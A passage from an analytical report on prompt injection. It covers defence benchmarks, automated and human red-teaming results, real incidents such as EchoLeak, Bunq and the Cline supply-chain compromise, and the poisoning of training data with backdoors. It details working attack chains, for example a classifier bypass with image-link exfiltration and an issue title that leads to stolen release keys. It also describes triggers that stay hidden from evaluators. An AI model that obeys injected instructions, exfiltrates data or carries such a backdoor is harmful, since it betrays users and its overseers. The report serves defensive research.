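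| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time, 76–95% for MELON |

On AgentDojo's own attacks, Spotlighting and the sandwich had let through as few as 1%, and Meta-SecAlign had reported 2%.

The attacks succeeded for fairly simple reasons. One attack on the sandwich defense, which repeats the user's request, presented the malicious steps as something the assistant had to complete before carrying out that request, so repeating it didn't help. Many of the texts that got past the detectors read like routine office rules, and a detector strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate email.

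MELON, a defense against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from the untrusted text, so MELON raises an alarm. An attack designed without knowledge of MELON still succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, it found text that misled the agent only in the run with the user's real request, and the success rate rose to 95%.

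These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. They had a lot of computing power, and in the tests of detectors they received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues say they were studying whether each defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. But anyone with an account can get some of the same feedback by sending hostile emails to their own assistant, and can revise the emails in private.

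The results are the strongest evidence against training on attacks collected in advance. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image classifiers, where meaningful robustness came only from optimising new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's more recent training works roughly this way, so the failure of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign doesn't show that OpenAI's approach will fail. The study didn't test any design like CaMeL.

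On a selection of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in all of them. A case counted as a human success if any one of the hundreds of participants succeeded. That is a reasonable way to count if others can copy a working attack.

### A public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report. Government institutes in Britain and the United States took part, as did several developers whose models were targets. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in shopping, healthcare, programming and other settings. They couldn't see which model was which. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes.

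Attacks succeeded against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A rate of 0.5% means about one success for every 200 attempts, and those attempts include early drafts and weak ideas. Successes continued at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

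Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, which is too strong. Their reason is that participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But the rates average over people of very different skill, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. An expert with more time, or an automated attacker, could do much better than the average.

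The organisers then took 2,679 of the successful attacks and tried them on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. So an attacker who beats the most robust model gets attacks that work on most of the others too.

One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that led models to respond as if they were inside a simulation with its own controls. Together, the attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

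Newer models can be much more robust. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the difference may be because Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, so nobody had written attacks for it. Across the models in the competition, general ability was only weakly related to robustness (r = −0.31, which could easily be chance), and the model's developer seemed to matter more.

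The 2,679 attacks became a benchmark, and the organisers keep most of them private so that developers can't train on them. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. New rounds keep the benchmark up to date, but each version is still a fixed set of attacks.

### Claude Fable 5.1 on the benchmark

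Developers usually publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) is unusually useful because it covers one model under several kinds of attack.

A newer version of the Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker's chance of success was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. The chance within fifteen attempts was 4.8% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from any other developer. For most of the others, it was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the safeguards that Anthropic built specifically against injection, while the other developers' models may have had some of theirs switched on.

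The scores for Fable 5.1 come from only five successes in 7,124 runs. A few more or fewer would change the percentages noticeably, but not enough to close the gap with other developers' models.

The benchmark itself is a larger source of uncertainty. Anthropic gave Opus 5's score within fifteen attempts as 2.0% in July, but by September it was 4.8%. Anthropic had used new data from Gray Swan to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and external testers now had to leave on the filters that block dangerous requests. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed. Scores on this benchmark are comparable only with others from the same version.

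### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Shade got 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan supplied two versions, and the stronger one had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios broken at least once. All the models could reason before acting. The probes in the last column scan what tools return.

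| Model | Older Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

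The stronger attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 about 65 times as often as the older one in the same scenarios, though the older attacker's results had suggested the model was close to secure. Against Opus 5, the success rate rose from under 3% to over 90%. Neither model had changed, so the low scores partly reflected the older attacker's limits.

Anthropic calls this a stress test and doesn't think it represents real attacks. Gray Swan trained and tested Shade on the same scenarios, whereas a real attacker seldom knows the target's exact setup and may attract attention by trying 200 times. These are good reasons not to expect a 57% success rate in ordinary use. But the test was too easy in another way. Gray Swan trained the older Shade against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. If it trained the stronger version the same way, neither version had a chance to learn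 from Fable 5.1's responses.

Probes cut the attack success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but the number of broken scenarios only fell from 38 to 36. So probes help a great deal against an attacker who gets one try, such as someone who sends a stranger a single email, but much less against one who can keep trying, unless someone notices the failed attempts and steps in.

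Measured robustness also depends on whether the model is allowed to reason. Without reasoning, the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 was 40.30%, about twice the rate with it. Gray Swan also found that some runs labelled as having no reasoning in previous system cards had allowed it.

### Which model the attacks broke

Fable 5.1 answered only some of the requests in these tests. Anthropic runs a filter that looks for dangerous requests about hacking, and when it blocks one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Coding tasks often set off this filter. In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, including every one that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered did.

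Zero successes in those 2,826 requests do not establish that Fable 5.1 itself is almost immune, because the filter chose which requests went to which model. If the requests were a random sample, the result would put the true rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But an injected instruction to steal passwords or install a program looks like hacking, so the filter may well have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8 and left the milder ones for Fable 5.1. Shade had also trained on earlier Claude models, and its attacks may suit Opus 4.8 better.

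Other results in the card support the idea that Fable 5.1 is more robust than its predecessors. Fable 5 and Opus 5 took the same test with the same kind of fallback, and some attacks succeeded against those models directly. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 let through four attacks in 5,471 runs that it handled itself. To measure Fable 5.1's own robustness to Shade, Anthropic could switch off the filter in a closed test, or send each request to one of the two models at random.

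The filter is meant to stop people misusing the model, but here it seems to have made injection easier, because a request that falls back to the older model gets that model's weaknesses. It hardly matters to users which model was at fault, since the filter is part of the product. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

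1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The older Shade attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 0.3% of attempts. Over 200 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.997^200, or about 45%. That would be about 18 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke only seven.

The attempts therefore weren't independent draws at the same rate in every scenario. Of Shade's 8,000 attempts, about 24 (0.3%) succeeded. All of these were in seven scenarios, where the success rate was about 1.7%. None of the 6,600 attempts in the other 33 scenarios succeeded. Successes were even more concentrated for Opus 5 in a test where models operated a computer through its screen. Five of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

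When success rates differ between scenarios, the average chance of breaking a scenario over repeated attempts is always lower than the average success rate would suggest. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of two scenarios. If the success rate per attempt is 1% in both, the chance of breaking each is about 63%. If it is 2% in one and zero in the other, the average rate is still 1%, but the chances are about 87% and zero, which average about 43%.

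So nobody can work out from an average rate how many targets a persistent attacker will break. The formula overestimates the risk for most scenarios and underestimates it for the weak ones. An attacker who can choose targets will look for the weak ones, and a company can't easily tell beforehand whether its product is among them. Surviving 200 attempts doesn't prove that a scenario is safe either, since the stronger Shade attacker broke 36 of the 40.

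Attackers can still succeed more often by trying repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, used a computer through the screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% by the eighth.

### Whether browser injection is solved

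According to a July 2026 headline, prompt injection in web browsers might be solved. A result in the September system card seems consistent with this. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios that it had kept out of training, with ten attempts at each. With all safeguards on, no attack succeeded. Without them, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, across ten scenarios, and Anthropic judged all 29 to be of low severity.

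Professional testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against the newer models. The testers could not see how Fable 5.1 responded or look for a way around the safeguards, so the test is closer to AgentDojo's fixed set than to the Shade tests. Even for replayed attacks, zero in 110 is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of scenarios.

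In the outside company's earlier test of Claude Code's auto mode, which used the same safeguards, none of the 720 attempts succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that setup that succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. The attack never told the agent to do anything harmful. The user asked for a summary of a web page, the page put ordinary obstacles in the way, and the agent took sensible-looking steps to get around them that led it to run the attacker's code.

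A few trials can't estimate the rate precisely, but they show that the measured rate of zero didn't hold against an attacker who had studied the system. None of the 72 scenarios in the commissioned test contained this kind of attack.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. OpenAI makes a similar point about alignment tests in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

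The browser result shows progress. Attacks that professionals had prepared for a recent model stopped working once Anthropic added its safeguards, which matters because many criminals will reuse known attacks instead of inventing new ones. But the 110 scenarios don't provide the evidence needed to support the headline, which would have to come from people attacking the current product and revising their attacks as they go.

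### What the developers disclose

Readers can criticise Anthropic's results in such detail because the company publishes so much. The card separates attempts from scenarios, gives results with and without safeguards, and counts the requests that fell back to another model. Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared Anthropic's disclosures with those of OpenAI and one other developer. Neither of those two had published how the attack success rate grows with repeated attempts, or how much its safeguards contribute.

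OpenAI's scores are harder to interpret. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of the indirect attacks worked. If attacks always work in a few scenarios and never in the rest, an attacker with fifteen attempts at each scenario would still break only about 3% of them. If every scenario is equally weak and the attempts are independent, the same attacker would break about 35%. A single percentage can't distinguish between these cases. It also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.1%, because the two companies used different attacks.

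Much of the comparable evidence on Google's models comes from outside Google, including from Gray Swan's competition and the scores in Anthropic's card. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also says no other known benchmark has had any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, either the model resists most existing attacks very well or few serious attackers have tried it so far. PromptArmor works on AI security and benefits from showing that models are vulnerable, although developers have the opposite incentive.

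Meta has helped outsiders by letting anyone download Meta-SecAlign, so Nasr and colleagues could attack it as hard as they liked. Outsiders can't examine a closed model as thoroughly, and its developer decides which safeguards are on during a test.

Models also change faster than the evidence about them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the new model's card again has a section on prompt injection. Results for one model are a poor guide to the next. For instance, Sonnet 5 without safeguards resisted the stronger Shade attacker better than the more capable Opus 5 did without them.

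### A test that would settle the matter

No experiment can prove that a defence will hold against every future attack. According to Nasr and colleagues, a test can at most fail to show that the defence is broken. But a good enough test could show whether training and safeguards make it rare for determined attackers to succeed.

Gray Swan has started something close to this. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it is running a three-week public bounty with large prizes for indirect injections against agents in the software that customers actually use. Reflection, which is one of the sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. To decide between the rival views, such a contest would need several further features:

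- Attackers get a full description of the safeguards, time to study the product, and enough money to make weeks of work worthwhile.
- Automated attackers train against the current product, fallback models included, and then face scenarios they haven't seen.
- The developer may detect and block repeated attempts, as it would in normal service, and reports how many honest tasks its safeguards disrupt.
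- A random share of requests bypasses the fallback, so that the results show which model failed.
- The organisers publish the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with the hours of work behind each success.
- The same people attack a contained design such as CaMeL, doing the same tasks, so that its guarantees and its loss of usefulness face the same test.

The curve of broken scenarios would be the most informative result. If it levelled off at a few per cent, and each success took an expert weeks and did little damage, OpenAI and Anthropic would have good evidence that they can make injection rare enough to accept. If it kept climbing towards 100%, which it nearly reached for the stronger Shade attacker within 200 attempts, a company would have to assume that a determined attacker will get through, and give the agent only permissions whose misuse it could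 tolerate.

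## What prompt injection has done to assistants in real use

Tests measure what attackers could do with prompt injection, but not what they have done. Security specialists disagree about whether it is already causing harm or is mainly something researchers demonstrate. Both sides can cite many reports, but the reports cover different kinds of events. Researchers have found many flaws in products that people use, and usually told the developers before publishing. Criminals, pranksters and website owners have planted instructions in web pages and emails, mostly with no known result. Attacks with confirmed victims are rare, and the best-documented one dates from February 2026.

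### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files and workplace chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a stranger could steal data from it by sending one email, without the employee clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes each step of the attack.

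Copilot reads an email only if its search finds it relevant to the employee's question, and the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. The researchers therefore wrote one long email with many sections, each presented as a guide to a routine subject such as leave or onboarding, and put the same instructions in every section. Search systems often split long documents into pieces and match each piece separately, so a question on any of these subjects could bring the instructions into the context window.

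Microsoft used a classifier to block prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ravia thinks such classifiers are hard to train because few good collections of real attacks exist.

Copilot couldn't send email, so the attack used a link in its answer to get the data out. The instructions told Copilot to take the most sensitive information it had and put it in an address on the attacker's server. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot write the address as an image, which browsers load automatically.

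The last barrier was that Copilot's page could load images only from approved domains, which didn't include the attacker's server. They did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it was given. The browser requested the image from that service, which then requested it from the attacker's server, delivering the data. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the employee would have noticed only an apparently broken image.

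Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the unusual links and embedded images from outside content. They also mention reports of an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. These changes restrict the model's inputs and outputs, but don't train it to recognize which instructions it should follow. Two of the weaknesses, the incomplete link filter and the exploitable Teams service, were ordinary web flaws that Microsoft could have fixed without making the model any harder to fool.

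Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores describe what a flaw would allow, whether or not anyone has used it. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product.

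### Other flaws in live products

ShadowLeak, which researchers reported in June 2025, was a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If a user had connected the tool to Gmail, hidden text in an email could make it collect private messages and visit a web address that contained them. OpenAI fixed the flaw by early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request to the attacker's address came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have had no record of it. The same paper says that ShadowLeak isn't evidence of a campaign against real users.

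Researchers also targeted AI browsers in 2025. Brave, itself a browser maker, found that hidden commands in a web page could take control of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, when a user asked for a summary of the page. The commands could expose the user's email. Brave also hid commands in images, and Comet obeyed them when the user took a screenshot. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, reported further demonstrations within two days of the launch of Atlas in October. In one, the agent clicked a button on a web page that silently replaced the user's clipboard with a malicious link, which the user might later paste into the address bar.

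Prompt injection can arrive through a bank transfer as well as a web page or an email. Anyone who transfers money can add a short description, and the assistant at Bunq, a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers, read these descriptions when a customer asked about recent transactions. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a controlled test in which a transfer of €0.02 made the assistant show the customer a false request to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, so it would have been far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. Bunq's filters caught a crude version of the attack but missed one that resembled normal transaction data. The bank then changed the system, and the testers confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

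In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that a web page could make the AI assistant Grok leak a user's chats, and that the attack still worked two months after Grok's developer learned of it. The same month, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) described a flaw in Amazon's coding agent that let a project folder with hostile contents leak data once a programmer opened it and sent the agent a message.

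A skilled researcher can find such flaws quickly. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists the reports that Johann Rehberger published daily in the first half of August, covering ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and many other tools. They are strong evidence that these products were vulnerable, and they show that injection works outside the laboratory. But Rehberger could choose his targets and publish only his successes, and his reports contain almost no information about how often criminals try such attacks.

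### What strangers have put on the web

Two large surveys have looked for planted instructions on public web pages. The larger published count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), which searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. It found 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, from only 285 hosts (roughly, separate websites).

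Two other search services, which scan internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts. The researchers sorted these by apparent purpose. Some had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
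| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

Much of this prompt injection comes from disputes between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages. In the Common Crawl results, the site's own operator had planted about 80% of the instructions. An artist who tells crawlers not to train on a portfolio uses the same technique as someone trying to steal data, but it would be odd to count the artist as an attacker. Of the 13 attempts to steal information, nine only asked the model to reveal its system prompt.

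Khodayari and colleagues tested how well the instructions work in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models were asked to summarise pages containing them. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The trials suggest that most of the instructions on the web today would fail, but they don't show whether any assistant in real use has obeyed one.

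Google published a similar survey of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each suspicious passage, and had people check the results. The survey found pranks, attempts to rank higher in AI answers, requests for AI visitors to leave, and one trap that led them to a page that never finished loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but most of these looked like experiments. Google saw no significant use of the advanced theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

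Google found that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no count, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. Google expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated because agents are now more valuable targets and criminals can automate more of the work. That is plausible, though four months is a short period for judging a trend.

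Both surveys are much better at finding crude attacks than skilled ones. They started by searching for tell-tale phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, but the EchoLeak email and the Bunq transfer worked because they contained no such phrases. A more thorough search wouldn't have found them either, because mailboxes and bank records aren't in a public archive. An attacker who wants one company's secrets has little reason to post the attack publicly.

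### What criminals have tried

Some attempts are plainly criminal. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that another security group, Unit 42, found a scam page with hidden text meant to get AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. It also describes criminals selling injection tools on closed forums in the summer of 2026.

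The tools start at about $150 a month and produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, for instance to upload financial files to the criminal's server. The invitations are probably the most worrying because some calendars add them automatically. An assistant that summarises the week may therefore read an invitation's text before the user has accepted or even noticed it.

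The sale of prompt injection tools doesn't show that they work. Proofpoint doubts that an assistant would even process the text that one tool hides in a PDF, and calls the techniques experimental. It says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation rather than observed attacks. It guesses that criminals have little incentive to change because they already do well by deceiving people. This fits Google's findings, and it explains the small number of attacks without assuming that the defences are good.

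By October 2026, attackers had used prompt injection in a phishing campaign. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes emails that the security company Barracuda examined. They contained a password-protected attachment that led to malware or a theft of login details, along with a hidden instruction for the reader's AI assistant to present the message as genuine or urgent. The instruction gave the sender a second chance of success with the same email for almost no extra effort. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant followed the hidden instruction.

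### Cline, an attack with real victims

Cline is an AI coding tool that programmers had installed more than five million times by early 2026. On 21 December 2025 its makers set up an agent to handle bug reports on GitHub, where they develop the software. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the setup pasted the report's title directly into the prompt of the agent, which could also run commands. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* had described this kind of weakness in GitHub projects the same month.

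Adnan Khan, a security researcher who publishes as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out how a bug report could lead to control of Cline's releases:

1. The title tells the agent to install a helper program before it starts work. Installing the program runs the attacker's code.
2. This code has few permissions of its own, but it can tamper with a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's automated jobs share.
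3. The job that builds Cline's nightly test version loads the tampered files and gives up the keys for publishing software.
4. The keys for test versions also work for the versions that ordinary users install.

Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour, but someone else had already tried the attack. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched an archive of public GitHub activity and recovered a deleted bug report from 28 January whose title contained an injected prompt. Its author had apparently copied the technique from a public copy of the project that Khan used for testing.

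Cline tried to cancel all the stolen keys. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it deleted the wrong key for npm, a public library from which programmers download software, and the page it used to check showed no active keys. On 17 February someone used the remaining key to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of 4,000 downloads. The number of machines could be lower than the headline suggests, since one machine or automated system can download a program several times.

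OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline says nobody delivered malicious code. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter making a point. But people who only wanted to update a coding tool got an agent with full access to their computers. The harm was modest because the intruder chose a fairly harmless program, and could have used the same key to deliver one that stole passwords.

#### Whether injection did the damage

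Khan wrote in February that the bug-report agent was the most obvious way in, but that this wasn't certain. Bargury's discovery makes it much more likely. The injected title, a matching piece of attack code and signs of tampering in the nightly builds from 31 January all fit the route Khan described. Bargury doesn't present a log of the agent obeying the title, so that step is a strong inference.

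On that reading, injection was necessary for this attack but did little by itself. Cline's bug-report agent had a small job and few direct permissions. The damage also required a shared cache, keys that worked for both kinds of release, and a failed attempt to cancel those keys. EchoLeak also began with injection and then relied on ordinary flaws.

The intruder could also get in without AI. A day before the attack on Cline, the same GitHub account attacked a test project of the software company New Relic by hiding a command in the name of a code branch, which ordinary software then ran. For this sort of attacker, prompt injection is another way to get initial access, and an unusually easy one because it takes only a bug report.

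Cline's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's competition, at 0.5%. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the agent carried out the injected instruction every time. The two results are compatible because the competition rate was an average over many scenarios and many poor attempts, while Khan had found one weak setup and a request that looked like routine preparation.

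Other attacks on coding agents from 2026 did not rely on prompt injection. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that researchers at the security company ESET found a large rise in malicious toolsets for AI agents. Anyone who installs one is installing a harmful program, whatever the model reads. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* traces the problem to documentation on 120 domains that referred to unregistered names. A criminal could register such a name and put malware there, and an agent that followed the documentation might install it. The documentation itself is genuine and contains no injected instructions.

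### Why the count could be too low

A successful injection can leave little evidence. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention it, and ShadowLeak's request went out from the developer's servers. Someone whose data leaked this way might learn of it months later, if at all, and would probably suspect a stolen password first. If an assistant gives slanted advice because of a hidden instruction, the user may think the assistant made a mistake.

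The evidence can also disappear. The intruder at Cline closed the bug report five minutes after opening it and changed its title to "user error", and somebody later deleted the report. Bargury could recover the original only because an outside archive copies public activity on GitHub. No such archive exists for private email, where the most damaging attacks would probably happen.

Companies may describe an incident by its last step. Cline's notice to users accurately reported an unauthorised publication, but anyone classifying incidents from such notices would record this one as a case of stolen keys rather than prompt injection. The AI Incident Database, a public register, documents the Cline attack with links to news reports, security companies' posts and Cline's own account. Such a register can include only what somebody has already investigated and published.

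### Why the count could be too high

Much of the reporting comes from companies that sell security products, including Zscaler, Barracuda and Proofpoint. Aim Security ended its account of EchoLeak with an advertisement for its own safeguards, and the account of the Bunq case comes from Blue41, the security company that found the flaw. Their technical findings can still be sound, and Microsoft and Bunq did repair the flaws. Their commercial incentive mainly affects which findings they publish and what they call them, so an "attack" in their reports can be a test, a failed attempt or a theft.

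A careless count could greatly inflate the number of injections. Counting every matching phrase in Common Crawl would give 27,860, but checking them leaves 12,075, and very few of those aim to steal anything. News outlets can exaggerate further. AI News (2026) reported Google's survey under the claim that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents, although Google had examined the pages, not any agents that read them.

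Developers of assistants have an incentive to play down harm. The evidence that EchoLeak harmed nobody is a statement from Microsoft, which had the most to lose if it had. The statement is probably true, because Microsoft was best placed to see what happened on its own servers and no contrary evidence has come out, but outsiders can't check it.

At least one prompt injection attack has reached thousands of downloads of real software, so the public record includes more than demonstrations. That record doesn't support the claim that prompt injection is already a major source of harm. The count of attacks is probably far off in both directions, and the errors don't cancel out, because overcounting mostly adds failed attempts and the attacks that go uncounted are mostly successful ones.

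### Reports that would settle it

The most useful change would be for each report to state how far an attack got: whether the hostile text reached the model, whether the model acted on it, whether a safeguard stopped the action, and whether data, money or software ended up where it shouldn't. Barracuda's emails are known to have reached the first stage at most. EchoLeak reached the last stage, but only in a test, while the attack on Cline reached it with real users. If every report gave this information, readers could count the cases at each stage separately.

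When a developer repairs a flaw, it could also publish what it looked for in its logs, how far back they went, and whether they would have recorded a successful attack. Readers could then judge how much weight to give a finding of "no evidence of exploitation", which means almost nothing if the records never existed. Such a search would require the developer to record which outside text was in an agent's context when it took each action, which raises privacy problems.

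Developers could estimate the overall rate of successful injections by having independent auditors examine a random sample of tasks, but the sample would need to be very large. If the auditors checked 100,000 tasks and found no successful injection, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an assistant that handles ten million tasks a day would have about 300 successful injections daily.

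Companies that use assistants could also plant decoys, such as a false password in a document that only the assistant has reason to open. If someone later tried the password, the company would know that data had leaked and have a good idea how, even if the attack left no other trace.

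## How much poisoned training data it takes to change a model

Experiments published since October 2025 suggest that some poisoning attacks need only a fixed number of documents, however large the training set is. Poisoned text, unlike a prompt injection, is diluted by the rest of a model's training data, and for years the size of training sets was the main reason to think large models were hard to poison. If an attacker had to write a fixed share of the text, poisoning a large model would take an impossible amount of writing.

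### How a model learns a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor during pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text, by adding documents in which a trigger always comes just before the behaviour the attacker wants. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built such documents from the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. Training on each one makes the model slightly more likely to produce nonsense after the trigger. Clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the link.

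The same team also planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example answers. Their examples paired harmful questions with refusals, except that questions ending with the trigger got compliant answers. The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

Ordinary tests miss this kind of backdoor because nobody running them types the trigger. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that closely resembled the trigger, the models nearly always kept refusing, so a near guess is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. A backdoor also doesn't have to make the model worse at anything else. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models with a much more dangerous backdoor averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

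### How outsiders reach the training data

Many datasets for training image models contain web addresses and captions rather than images, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or infringe copyright. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images, perhaps years later, when some of the domains have expired and are for sale.

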